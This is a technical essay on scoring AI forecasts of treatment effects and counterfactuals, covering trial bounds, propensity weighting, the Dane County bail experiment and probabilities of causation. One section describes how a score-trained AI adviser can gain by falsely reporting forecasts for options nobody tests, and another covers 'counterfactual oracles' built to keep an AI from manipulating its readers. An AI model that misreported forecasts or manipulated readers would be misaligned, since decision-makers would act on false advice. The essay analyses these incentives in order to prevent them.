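People want AI forecasters largely for questions that no trial will answer, because the trial would be too slow, too expensive or unethical. A good score on past trials supports trust in such a forecast to the extent that the new action resembles those in the sample. But researchers tend to test interventions that seem promising, are safe enough for an ethics board, and can be given to half the participants and withheld from the rest. They seldom test actions like closing a hospital or abolishing a tax, and the 36 papers on which Vivalt's models did well include few actions of that size.

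Small differences between trials can matter as well. In the contest run by Wang and colleagues, one open model had to predict the result of a drug trial called MIRACLE. It found a very similar earlier trial, MARVEL, but did not account for MIRACLE enrolling precisely the patients MARVEL had excluded. Judging the effect of such a difference is harder than finding the nearest tested case, and every question about an untested action requires it.

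An evaluator can measure some of this by holding back a whole class of interventions, such as those involving cash payments, checking that no close relative remains among the examples used to correct or train the model, and seeing how much the error grows. A modest increase would support using the model for interventions slightly different from those already tested. Li and Ji's rewritten messages provide another test, because anyone can say which direction the predicted effect should move when a message is reversed, even though nobody had run a trial of the reversed messages. Failing this test, as GPT-4o-mini did for behaviour, is good reason to reject the predictions, but passing it does not show that the size of the predicted effect is right.

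Decision-makers who plan to act on an AI's advice can randomize some of the decisions it recommends to test those actions in trials. Vivalt suggests using forecasts to choose which trials to run, giving priority to questions where the models' forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a policy.

### From averages to individuals

A model can simulate the same patient with the treatment and then, with her memory wiped, without it, so both potential outcomes can be observed, which is impossible in a trial. Persson and colleagues explain that this does not escape the fundamental problem of causal inference, because the procedure recovers the treatment's effect on the outcomes the model generates, which may not match its effect on any human being.

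Models are noticeably less accurate about individuals than about averages, even when the true answer is known. Li and Ji's simulated participants missed the answers given by the people they represented by about 25 points out of 100. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study which found that "digital twins", simulations built to match particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views. In a trial, the closest thing to a finding about who benefits is an interaction, where an effect depends on some other condition. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt by Cui and colleagues to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

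An evaluator can use trials to score some of these finer claims. If a sepsis trial is large enough to estimate separate effects for older and younger patients, she can score a forecast for each group, though with a larger standard error. She can keep dividing the patients until the groups are too small to be informative, but each result will still be an average. In the 60/40 trial of the previous section, two AIs could both forecast the 20-point gain and get a perfect score, even if one told a recovered patient that the treatment caused her recovery and the other told her that it probably did not.

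## Randomizing the decisions an AI recommends

An organization that acts on an AI's advice can gather evidence from its own decisions instead of waiting for someone else's trial, but if it always follows the advice, it only sees the outcomes of the options the AI recommended. Suppose a program advises against steroids for certain patients, and a hospital's doctors always follow it. The hospital will have no records of such patients who received steroids. The program's claim that steroids would not have helped them could be badly wrong, and no amount of this data would contradict it.

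### Decisions that hide their own mistakes

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome. The standard example is bail, where judges have to predict what a defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could improve on the judges' decisions. The data come from those past decisions, so they show crimes only by defendants whom judges released. If the algorithm would have released a man whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what he would have done. Released defendants with the same age and criminal record may not be a reliable guide, because the judge may have jailed him for something that was apparent in the courtroom but not recorded in the file.

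The missing outcomes also make mistaken detentions much harder to see than mistaken releases. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is on record, but the record of a person jailed who would have caused no trouble looks just like that of a justified detention. A court that jailed everyone an algorithm rated as dangerous could therefore never discover that the algorithm was too harsh.

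Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) note in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that several teams, including Kleinberg's, have relied on courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges in these courts see similar defendants, so the behavior of people whom only the lenient judges release gives some idea of how the people jailed by the strict judges would have behaved if released. This does not help with defendants whom every judge would jail.

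### Taking the other option with a known probability

A more direct remedy is to take the other option now and then, by a random draw whose probability the evaluator knows. That probability is the option's propensity. Let Y(1) be the outcome under the option the AI recommends and Y(0) the outcome under the other one. Write p for the propensity of the other option in a given case, and let T be 1 if the draw selects it and 0 if it does not. For each case, the evaluator takes the observed outcome Y and calculates

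T × Y / p

With probability p, the draw selects the other option, the observed outcome is Y(0), and the result is Y(0)/p. Otherwise the result is zero. The expected result is therefore

p × Y(0)/p + (1 − p) × 0 = Y(0)

and the average over all cases estimates the mean of Y(0), even though nobody took the other option in most of them. This is inverse-propensity weighting. At a propensity of 10%, each case in which the hospital takes the other option stands in for ten. The method requires p to be above zero in every case, and the draw must not depend on anything about the patient except what the evaluator used to set p.

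Suppose a hospital follows the AI's recommendation with probability 0.9 in each of 1,000 cases. It takes the other option 100 times, and 55 of those patients recover. The AI had predicted that 40% would. The weighted estimate is 55/0.1/1,000, or 55%, and its standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/100), about 5 points. The AI's prediction is three standard errors below the estimate. If the true rate were 40%, a result this high would occur about twice in a thousand tries, so the evaluator can reject the prediction.

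That standard error treats the 100 cases as fixed. The plain average also varies with how often the draw selects the other option, which raises its standard error to about 7 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases removes this extra variation, and here the result is simply 55 out of 100.

The rejected claim is about an average, so the result doesn't show what the other option would have done for any one of the 900 patients for whom the hospital followed the AI's recommendation.

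Weighting matters more when propensities differ. For example, half of the 1,000 patients might be mild cases, for whom the hospital takes the other option 20% of the time, and half severe cases, for whom it takes that option 10% of the time. If 80 of the 100 mild patients who get the other option recover, and 15 of the 50 severe ones do, the raw recovery rate is 95 out of 150, or 63%. This is too high because mild patients are overrepresented. The weighted estimate is (80/0.2 + 15/0.1)/1,000, or 55%.

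An evaluator can use the same weights to score forecasts for individual patients by replacing Y with the squared error of the forecast. An AI that forecasts a 40% chance for every patient would average 0.27, and one that forecasts 55% for every patient would average 0.25. An AI that forecasts 80% for mild cases and 30% for severe ones would have a lower average error, 0.185, because it tells the two kinds of patient apart.

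Rare draws give noisy estimates. With a success rate of 55% and the same p in every case, the standard error over 1,000 cases is √(0.2475/(1,000p)):

| Propensity of the other option | Expected uses in 1,000 cases | Standard error | Cases needed for a 5-point standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2.2 points | 198 |
| 10% | 100 | 5.0 points | 990 |
| 5% | 50 | 7.0 points | 1,980 |
| 1% | 10 | 15.7 points | 9,900 |

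At 1%, the AI's 15-point error would be too small to distinguish from the noise. Every row of the last column works out to about 99 uses of the other option, so a lower propensity spreads those uses over more cases and more time without reducing their number. If the recommended option succeeds 70% of the time, those 99 uses result in about 15 fewer successes. Losing 15 clicks matters little to a website, but 15 more deaths from sepsis would be far more serious. A hospital that believed the AI's forecast would have expected about 30 such deaths beforehand.

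Doctors would refuse to randomize some patients. Suppose they exempt 300 of the 1,000 because the other option looks too dangerous, and that option succeeds for 55% of the remaining 700 who receive it. Its success rate over all 1,000 could then be anywhere from 38.5%, if it would have failed for every exempt patient, to 68.5%, if it would have worked for all of them. The AI's 40% falls inside that range, so the evaluator can't reject it for the whole group. The evaluator can still reject 40% as a claim about the 700, but the patients for whom a wrong answer would be most serious are likely to be among the 300.

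Staff who override the draw cause a less visible problem. Suppose the draw selects the other option for 100 patients, but doctors refuse it to the 20 sickest, 3 of whom would have recovered with it. If 52 of the remaining 80 recover, the recorded recovery rate is 65%, which is 10 points higher than the 55% rate if all 100 had received the option.

### Randomizing whether a judge sees the advice

Where the law requires a person to make the decision, evaluators can't assign the action at random, but they can randomize whether that person sees the AI's advice. This tests whether people decide better with the advice, whereas randomizing the action tests the AI's forecasts of what each option leads to. Even if every forecast is accurate, people may not decide better, because they can ignore the forecasts or follow them in the wrong cases.

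Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they believe was the first randomized trial of how risk scores affect real judges. At a first hearing, the judge either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return, or requires cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. Clerks calculated the scores and recommendation for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A court employee assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not influence them, so this was about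 as good as choosing cases at random.

The preliminary data covered 1,891 people. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of 948 cases with it. New crimes followed in 28.0% of cases without the printout and 27.3% of cases with it.

Although the totals were equal, the printout changed some of the decisions about who got cash bail. In their follow-up, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the formula 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation (standard error 2.0). When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 173 cases with the printout and 149 without. When it recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail anyway in 70 cases with the printout and 89 without, so the increase and the decrease nearly cancelled.

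To find out whether the extra agreement was an improvement, Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the person would do on a signature bond. A mistake is either a harmful release, after which the person misses court or commits a crime, or needless bail, imposed on someone who would have behaved. Nobody can count needless bail, because nobody sees how the people given bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But randomization makes the share of people who would behave on a signature bond the same, on average, in both groups. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, and is recorded as behaving, or needless bail. So if the printout lowers the share who get a signature bond and behave by one percentage point, it must raise the share given needless bail by one point. The experiment therefore identifies the change in the error rate, but not the error rate in either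 group.

In the first analysis, for example, the share of people who got a signature bond and missed court rose from 23.1% without the printout to 23.3% with it, and the share who got one and appeared fell from 51.6% to 51.1%. Harmful releases therefore rose by 0.2 points and needless bail by 0.6, for a total increase in mistakes of 0.8 points, with a standard error of nearly 4 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for the details of each case, also found no significant change in mistakes for any of the three outcomes. This is good evidence against a large benefit, but the printout could have prevented several mistakes per hundred cases without the trial detecting it. There is also some doubt about the outcome records, because 18% of people missed court in the follow-up's data, described as slightly updated, compared with 30% in the first analysis.

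The study's definition of a mistake does not depend on whether bail would have prevented a crime. Bail counts as correct even for someone who would commit a crime under either decision. Imai and colleagues tried to separate such people from those whose crimes bail would prevent. This means sorting people into the response types of the 60/40 trial, which requires assumptions beyond randomization.

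The formula's error rate is harder to compare with the judge's because no court let the formula decide alone. In 7.4% of the cases with the printout, the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed bail, so nobody observed whether the person would have offended if released. Each of these cases counts as a mistake by the formula if the person would have offended and as a mistake by the judge if not. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest differences in error rates that the missing outcomes allow, which are at most about 15 percentage points apart. That range was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would impose more needless bail than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model from Meta that received the formula's inputs and chose between bail and release.

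Llama 3 is far weaker than current models. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. The model received none of this. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a current model with the full file would do. But researchers can test a newer model without another experiment in court, because the method requires only the model's recommendation for each old case.

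In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The trial required a long wait for outcomes. Dane County randomized cases from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019 and planned to follow each person for two years. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab expected to finish its final report in the summer of 2022, but the summary by Danser, Greiner and colleagues, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, is dated January 2024. The follow-up by Ben-Michael and colleagues, published in a journal in September 2025, still used interim data. A formula with fixed weights may still be in use after eight years, but a language model will have been replaced many times by then. Evaluators can shorten the wait by scoring an earlier outcome, such as whether the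 person turns up for the next hearing, provided it predicts the one they care about.

### Why an adviser can gain by misreporting the rejected option

So far we have assumed that the AI's forecasts are fixed in advance. If developers train an AI on its scores, the scoring method will influence what it forecasts, and a method that scores only the forecast for the chosen option can reward false forecasts about the other option.

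Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of surviving with steroids and a 10% chance without them. A program forecasts the chance of survival for each option, and the doctor picks the option with the higher forecast. The program's penalty is the squared error of its forecast for that option. If it forecasts 60% with steroids and 10% without, the doctor gives steroids and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If it forecasts 5% and 10%, the doctor withholds them and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The false forecast improves the program's score because death without steroids is easier to predict than survival with them. Nobody checks the 5% forecast, since the patient never gets the drug. Training that rewards low penalties will favour such forecasts even without any intention to deceive.

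Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a similar problem among human experts. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each possible action and earn money for improving on the previous forecast. A manager then acts on the final forecasts. Suppose the market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance, and an expert thinks the true figures are 70% and 80%. If she is honest, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she added nothing to the forecast for B. If she corrects A's figure to 70% but falsely pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and she gets paid for the correction. Lying about B costs her nothing, because the market cancels all bets on the developer who isn't hired.

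The remedy is again to randomize. The decision-maker commits to taking every action with nonzero probability, a condition called full support, and divides the chosen action's score by the probability of choosing it, called its propensity. If d is that probability and s is the ordinary score, the action contributes d × s/d = s to the expected total, so a forecaster can't gain by shifting the probabilities. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same division to score programs that advise on repeated decisions.

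In the steroid example, suppose the doctor picks the treatment with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Honest forecasts then have an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever treatment the doctor favours. The false 5% forecast for steroids raises that treatment's contribution from 0.24 to 0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 × 0.05², about 0.54, so the total nearly doubles to 0.63.

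Chen and colleagues prove that full support is necessary as well as sufficient for honesty always to be the only best policy. The main idea of the proof is that if two experts disagree only about an action the decision-maker will never choose, any given report earns both of them the same expected score. No scoring rule can therefore make each of them strictly prefer her own honest report.

They also show that the cost grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. An action with a 1% chance has its score multiplied by 100, so whoever pays the experts must be able to make an occasional very large payment. Scores that are usually small and occasionally huge also make a poor training signal for an AI, for the same reason that rare draws gave noisy estimates above. The decision-maker must also be willing to take an action that everyone expects to be worse. For example, a hospital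 cannot give one patient in a hundred a drug it believes will kill them in order to keep a program's forecasts honest.

One way to avoid this is to ask a single expert for one recommendation instead of a forecast for every action, a contrast Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) draw in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A developer could reward a program in proportion to how well the patient does, so that its best policy is to recommend the best treatment, without any randomization. But such a reward gives the program no reason to be right about the treatment it advises against, so it can't support an answer to a counterfactual question. The approach also assumes that the adviser has no other stake in the choice. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scores that keep advisers honest even when they have one.

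*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several other substitutes for randomization, including competition between advisers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) develops a version in which two or more advisers receive scores that sum to zero, and the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action. If two advisers both understate the benefit of steroids, either can gain by giving the true figure, because the doctor will then use steroids and the rival's forecast will score worse. In equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the best action. However, the forecasts for the other actions remain untested, and competition does not protect against a mistake that all the advisers share, as two copies of the same model might.

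### Scoring an answer only when nobody reads it

A forecast can also change the outcome it is about, whether or not the reader faces a choice between treatments. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. They worry that a very capable one might earn its reward by manipulating its readers. Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With some small probability, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. They call this an erasure. In all other cases the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anyone looks at the answer. Its reward is

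R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is best on average when o equals the expected value of F. During an erasure the answer can't affect F, so the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with a diagram of two parallel worlds, in which the reward depends only on the one where the answer goes unread.

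Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A public prediction was partly self-fulfilling, because the company then earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. If the network publicly predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earned 7.8. The network learned only from erasures, and its error there fell to zero, while its error on the public predictions did not. A network scored on the public predictions could have predicted 10.5 for that company and been exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But that prediction would have been useless as an estimate of the 6 the company would have earned without it.

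Erasures provide a control group, like the Dane County cases in which the judge saw no printout, and the oracle's answer is about that group. If a doctor asks whether a patient will survive, the oracle forecasts whether the patient would survive with the care she would get if nobody saw the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure happens. A question about steroids therefore still requires doctors to give steroids to some patients by lot. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle's forecast might then account for the effect of people reading the second oracle's answer.

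Erasures are harder to justify when the answers matter. If they happen in 1% of cases, collecting a hundred scored answers takes about 10,000 questions, and one of the hundred answers that nobody reads may be a warning of an epidemic. A decision that a government faces once in a generation will never produce a hundred scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the AI's model of the world, so people can read every answer, but the answers are then only as good as that model.

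## Limits that data place on counterfactual probabilities

A trial can't show whether the treatment saved a particular patient, but it can put an upper limit on how many patients the treatment could have saved. Suppose a trial shows that at most 60% of patients would have recovered with the treatment and not without it, and an AI tells 80% of patients that they are in this group. The AI is wrong about at least a quarter of those it told. Data can therefore show that some answers about unit-level counterfactuals are false without showing which ones.

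### What the 60/40 trial allows

The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is the share of units that succeed with the action and would fail without it. These are the units we have been calling helped. In the 60/40 trial, 60% of patients succeed with the action and 40% without it. Every helped patient succeeds with the action, so at most 60% of patients are helped. Every helped patient also fails without the action, and 60% of patients do that, so the ceiling is the same. The floor comes from the average effect. The share helped minus the share hurt is 20%, and the share hurt can't be negative, so at least 20% are helped. In general:

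max[0, P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(Y(1) = 1), P(Y(0) = 0)]

which here gives 0.20 ≤ PNS ≤ 0.60.

Better reasoning could not narrow this interval, because a real population could have the value at either end. In the earlier table, the treatment helps 20% of patients in population A and 60% in population C, and both populations produce exactly these trial results.

For a patient who received the action in the trial and recovered, the probability of necessity is the PNS divided by 0.60, so it lies between one third and 1.

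In *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) connect this to the courts' frequent practice of holding someone responsible for a harm only if the exposure more than doubled its risk. If RR is the outcome's rate with the exposure divided by its rate without it, and nothing confounds the comparison, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR. A doubled risk therefore guarantees a probability of at least one half, but a ratio below two doesn't show that the probability is below one half. The ratio in our trial is 60/40, or 1.5, so the probability is at least one third and could be as high as 1. An AI that tells a recovered patient "it probably wasn't the treatment, because the ratio is below two" has claimed more than the trial supports.

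### Adding records of what patients chose

Tian and Pearl narrow the interval by adding observational data, meaning records of people who took the action or went without it when no experimenter decided for them. Suppose the records for the same population look like this:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Acted | 15% | 35% |
| Did not act | 30% | 20% |

Every helped patient either acts and succeeds or doesn't act and fails. These two groups make up 35% of the population (15% plus 20%), so at most 35% of patients are helped. The trial still gives a lower bound of 0.20, so the interval narrows to 0.20 to 0.35. An AI that puts the PNS at 0.45 passes the test based on the trial alone but fails the combined one. So does an AI that arrives at 0.36 by assuming the two potential outcomes are independent, as they are in population B.

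On their own, the records suggest that the action is harmful, since 30% of the patients who acted succeeded and 60% of the others did, but the patients who acted were in worse shape to begin with. The trial shows that 40% of all patients would succeed without the action. The half of the population who did not act account for 30 of those 40 percentage points. The other 10 must come from the half who did act, so only 20% of them would have succeeded without the action. The same subtraction shows that 90% of the patients who did not act would have succeeded with it. The action therefore raises success from 20% to 30% among the patients who took it and from 60% to 90% among the others.

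We can now repeat the trial's argument within each group. Helped patients who acted make up between 5% and 15% of the population, and helped patients who did not act make up between 15% and 20%. Adding these gives 20% to 35% again. Write a and b for the trial's success rates with and without the action, and s for the overall success rate in the records. The full bounds are then:

- PNS is at least the largest of 0, a − b, s − b and a − s.
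- PNS is at most the smallest of a, 1 − b, the share who acted and succeeded plus the share who did not act and failed, and a − b plus the share who acted and failed plus the share who did not act and succeeded.

In the example, the four lower limits are 0, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, and the four upper limits are 0.60, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.85. Tian and Pearl derived these formulas by linear programming, which finds the smallest and largest PNS among all populations that fit the data. Again, no tighter interval is therefore possible without further assumptions.

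The extra data narrow the bounds for some patients but not for others. For a patient whom the trial assigned to the action and who recovered, the probability of necessity now lies between 0.20/0.60 and 0.35/0.60, or 0.33 and 0.58. For a patient who took the action outside the trial and recovered, it still lies between 5/15 and 15/15, or 0.33 and 1. An evaluator therefore has to know how a patient came to be treated before testing a claim that the treatment saved her.

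The lower limits can also reveal benefits that don't show up in the average. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, a bachelor's thesis (Maringgele, 2025), describes a hypothetical educational programme that has an average effect near zero but helps between 12% and 23% of students. To see how this could happen, suppose half the students pass in each arm of a trial, but 60% pass when they choose for themselves. Some students must be choosing what suits them, and the limit s − b shows that the programme helps at least 10% of students, so an AI would be wrong to say that it made no difference to anyone.

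These limits hold only if the trial and the records describe the same population and the same action. Tian and Pearl provide a partial check. In our example, if the two sources match, the trial's success rate with the action must be between 15%, the share of people in the records who acted and succeeded, and 65%, the share left after removing those who acted and failed. A result outside that range would mean that the sources don't match, but they can differ even when the result falls inside it. For example, trials often exclude the frailest patients, whom hospital records include.

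### Assuming that nobody is hurt

If we assume monotonicity, meaning that the action hurts nobody, only population A remains possible, so the PNS is exactly 0.20. With the records added, the probability of necessity is one third both for patients who took the action outside the trial and for patients treated in it.

Epidemiologists often calculate a similar quantity, the attributable fraction, from records alone. It is the success rate among those who acted minus the rate among the rest, divided by the rate among those who acted. Here that is (0.30 − 0.60)/0.30 = −1, which can't be a probability. Tian and Pearl show that even under monotonicity the formula needs a correction for confounding. The correction is the success rate among those who did not act minus the trial's success rate without the action, divided by the share who acted and succeeded. Here it is (0.60 − 0.40)/0.15 = 4/3, which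 brings the total to 1/3.

The trial can't confirm monotonicity, because its results would be the same for populations A and C. It could refute monotonicity by showing a lower success rate with the action than without it. Adding the records allows a stronger test, because an action that hurts nobody can't lower the success rate among the patients who took it or among those who didn't. Suppose the records showed that only 23% of the population, instead of 30%, didn't act and succeeded. Then patients who acted but would have succeeded without acting would make up 17% of the population, while those who acted and succeeded would make up only 15%. The action must then have hurt at least 2% of the population, even though it raised the success rate by 20 points in the trial.

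The original figures pass this test. Tian and Pearl prove that any data that pass could have come from a population in which nobody is hurt, so the same data cannot support a stricter test. But the original figures could also have come from a population in which 15% are hurt.

Whether monotonicity is believable depends on how researchers define the action and the outcome. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2026) uses 42,136 survey responses collected within three days of televised election debates. The action is being interviewed after the debate instead of before it, and the outcome is whether people later vote the way they told the interviewer they would. Monotonicity then means that a debate may help people make up their minds but never confuses those who already had. Jun and Lee contrast this with a study of a biased 1989 debate in Brazil,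 where the same assumption would fail because a voter whom the debate won over to another candidate would count as inconsistent.

Jun and Lee had only observational data, with which monotonicity alone leaves the probability of necessity anywhere between 0 and 1. They therefore also assumed that people interviewed later, and so closer to the election, are at least as likely to be consistent even without a debate. Together, the two assumptions cap the probability of necessity at an estimated 0.84%, with a 95% upper limit of 1.98%. They also cap the persuasion rate, the share of otherwise inconsistent voters whom a debate would make consistent, at an estimated 3.37%, with an upper limit of 7.91%. If an AI told consistent voters interviewed after a debate that there was a 10% chance they would have been inconsistent without it, anyone who accepts both assumptions could reject that answer. The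 data can also count against the assumptions, because together they imply that people interviewed after the debate are at least as consistent as those interviewed before it.

### Scoring an answer against an interval

Let L and U be the ends of the interval and q the AI's answer. A simple rule gives a penalty of:

- (L − q)² if q is below L
- 0 if q is between L and U
- (q − U)² if q is above U

An answer of 0.45 receives no penalty under the trial alone and a penalty of (0.45 − 0.35)² = 0.01 after the records narrow the interval. If the endpoints L and U are right, the true value lies between them, so the penalty can be smaller than the answer's actual squared error but never larger.

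A zero penalty means only that the data do not refute the answer, so evaluators should report such answers separately from those known to be correct. Otherwise an AI could look accurate because most of its questions had wide intervals. Using the midpoint, 0.275, as the reference answer would penalize the correct answer of 0.20 in population A and give full marks to 0.275, which is false there.

The interval describes a population, but an AI usually talks to one patient at a time. If it tells one woman there was a 90% chance that she was a patient the treatment helps, that doesn't contradict the 35% ceiling, because she may be unusual. The evaluator has to ask the question about a random sample of patients and check whether the average answer falls within the interval. If the AI answers only yes or no, and says yes for 45% of the population, it is wrong about at least 10% of the population,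 since the treatment helps at most 35%. For the probability of necessity, the average should cover only patients who acted and succeeded.

Evaluators can also ask the AI for the interval itself. The endpoints depend only on observable quantities, so unlike the PNS they are identified and can serve as reference answers. Given the trial and the records, the correct answer is "between 0.20 and 0.35". An answer of "between 0.20 and 0.25" is more precise than the data justify, while "between 0 and 1" includes values that the data rule out. This works best when the evaluator supplies all the information, since an AI that knows more about the patients may have good reason to give a narrower range.

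In practice, the endpoints are estimates, and an AI shouldn't lose marks because of noise in them. Suppose the trial has 500 patients in each arm and there are 1,000 records. The standard error is about 0.031 for the floor of 0.20 and about 0.015 for the ceiling of 0.35. Widening each end by 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 0.14 to 0.38, so an answer of 0.45 still fails. With only 50 records, the widened ceiling would be 0.48, and 0.45 would pass.

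When two upper limits are nearly equal, the estimated ceiling tends to be too low because it is the smaller of two noisy estimates. In the trial alone, both upper limits are 0.60, and with 500 patients in each arm the estimate is about 1.2 points too low on average. The interval therefore tends to be too narrow, which penalizes some acceptable answers. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives confidence intervals for the endpoints that cover such ties, where the usual method of resampling the data fails.

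They also calculate how much data an evaluator needs. If m people take part in the trial, split equally, and there are n records, the 95% margin of error for the most variable of the four upper limits is at most

1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n))

A margin of 0.05 therefore requires 1,921 people in each source, compared with 6,147 under an earlier calculation. In simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300. But that average kept the errors' signs, so overestimates cancelled underestimates, and 1,921 is the safer guide.

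### Why no score can find the truth inside the interval

Even a more sophisticated score cannot reward the true PNS within the interval. To show why, we split population A by who acts outside the trial and compare it with a new population D. All figures are shares of the whole population.

| Response type | A: acts | A: does not act | D: acts | D: does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 5% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
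| Hurt | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Always succeeds | 10% | 30% | 0% | 25% |
| Never succeeds | 35% | 5% | 25% | 0% |

In trials, 60% of people in both population A and population D succeed with the action and 40% succeed without it. The records for the two populations also match, with 15% acting and succeeding, 35% acting and failing, 30% succeeding without acting and 20% failing without acting. But the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the probability that a person would succeed with the action and fail without it, is 0.20 in population A and 0.35 in population D.

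Let W be all the data the evaluator collects from the trial and the records, and let S(q, W) be any score that depends only on the answer and those data. W has the same probability distribution in both populations, so every answer q has the same expected score in both:

E_A[S(q, W)] = E_D[S(q, W)]

For the score to reward the truth, 0.20 must have a higher expected score than 0.35 in population A and a lower one in population D. The equation means that the score cannot meet both requirements. If it favours 0.20, it is wrong in D, and if it favours neither answer, it doesn't reward the truth in either population.

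The proof holds for any sample size and any S, however complicated. S could be a neural network or a panel of experts, provided that its only information about the population is W. The same argument applies to any two values of an unidentified quantity that fit the same observable distribution.

An evaluator may still prefer 0.20 because she thinks treatments of this kind rarely hurt anyone. That may be a sensible judgment, but an AI trained on her scores will learn her opinion. If she instead trains it with the interval rule, the score will not move its answer closer to the truth once the answer is inside the interval. Its final answer will depend on its earlier training and on chance. To distinguish A from D, she needs either another kind of evidence or an assumption, such as monotonicity, that excludes one of them.

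### How far recent work narrows the intervals

Most attempts to narrow the interval divide the population into groups, bound the share helped in each, and add the results, as was done with the records. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds this way from covariates, which are background characteristics such as age. Suppose age split the patients in the 60/40 trial into two halves, and the action raised the success rate from 20% to 30% in one half and from 60% to 90% in the other. The trial alone would then put the share helped between 0.20 and 0.35.

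*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) extends this to cases where researchers know only part of the causal structure. For example, a researcher may know that the treatment doesn't affect a patient's age or sex, and have results by age and by sex but not by both together. The method turns each fact into a constraint, and a computer searches for the smallest and largest PNS that satisfy all the constraints. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) covers treatments and outcomes with more than two values. The table shows how much each method narrowed intervals in its own examples.

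| Source | Example | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Li | One covariate, average of 1,000 simulations | 0.214 | 0.162 |
| Xie and Li | Six covariates, average of 1,000 simulations | 0.397 | 0.317 |
| Xie and Li | One confounder and one mediator, average of 1,000 simulations | 0.283 | 0.231 |
| Shu and colleagues | Three treatments for high blood pressure, invented data | 0.160 | 0.079 |
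| Shu and colleagues | Four levels of support for students, invented data | 1 | 0.966 |
| Shu and colleagues | Three treatments and three outcomes, average of 10,000 simulations | 0.169 | 0.166 |

Xie and Li measure their improvement against the Tian and Pearl bounds. An older method that uses the single best covariate had already achieved much of that improvement, reaching 0.325 with six covariates, against their 0.317. A mediator is a variable through which the treatment acts, such as blood pressure for a drug that prevents strokes. Including one makes the search harder, and Xie and Li warn that it may get stuck before it finds the true extremes. This is a serious fault for grading, because the reported interval would then be too narrow and the evaluator could penalize a correct answer.

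In the blood pressure example, earlier bounds put the share of patients who would do well on the first treatment, badly on the second and moderately on the third between 0.428 and 0.588. The new bounds put it between 0.509 and 0.588, which is enough to refute an AI's claim that such patients are a minority. But in random simulations the new bounds were narrower in only about 17% of cases, and the average gain was tiny.

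In their example about students, Shu and colleagues calculate limits on the proportion of students passing without support who would also pass with light or moderate support but fail with intensive support. They mistakenly give the lower limit as 0.344. Their own figures give 0.0125 divided by 0.363, which is 0.034. The interval therefore hardly narrows, and an evaluator who used the published limit would wrongly reject an answer of 0.2. Shu and colleagues prove that their general formulas are valid but only conjecture that they are the tightest possible for any number of values. If the conjecture is false, an evaluator using the formulas will accept some wrong answers but will not reject right ones.

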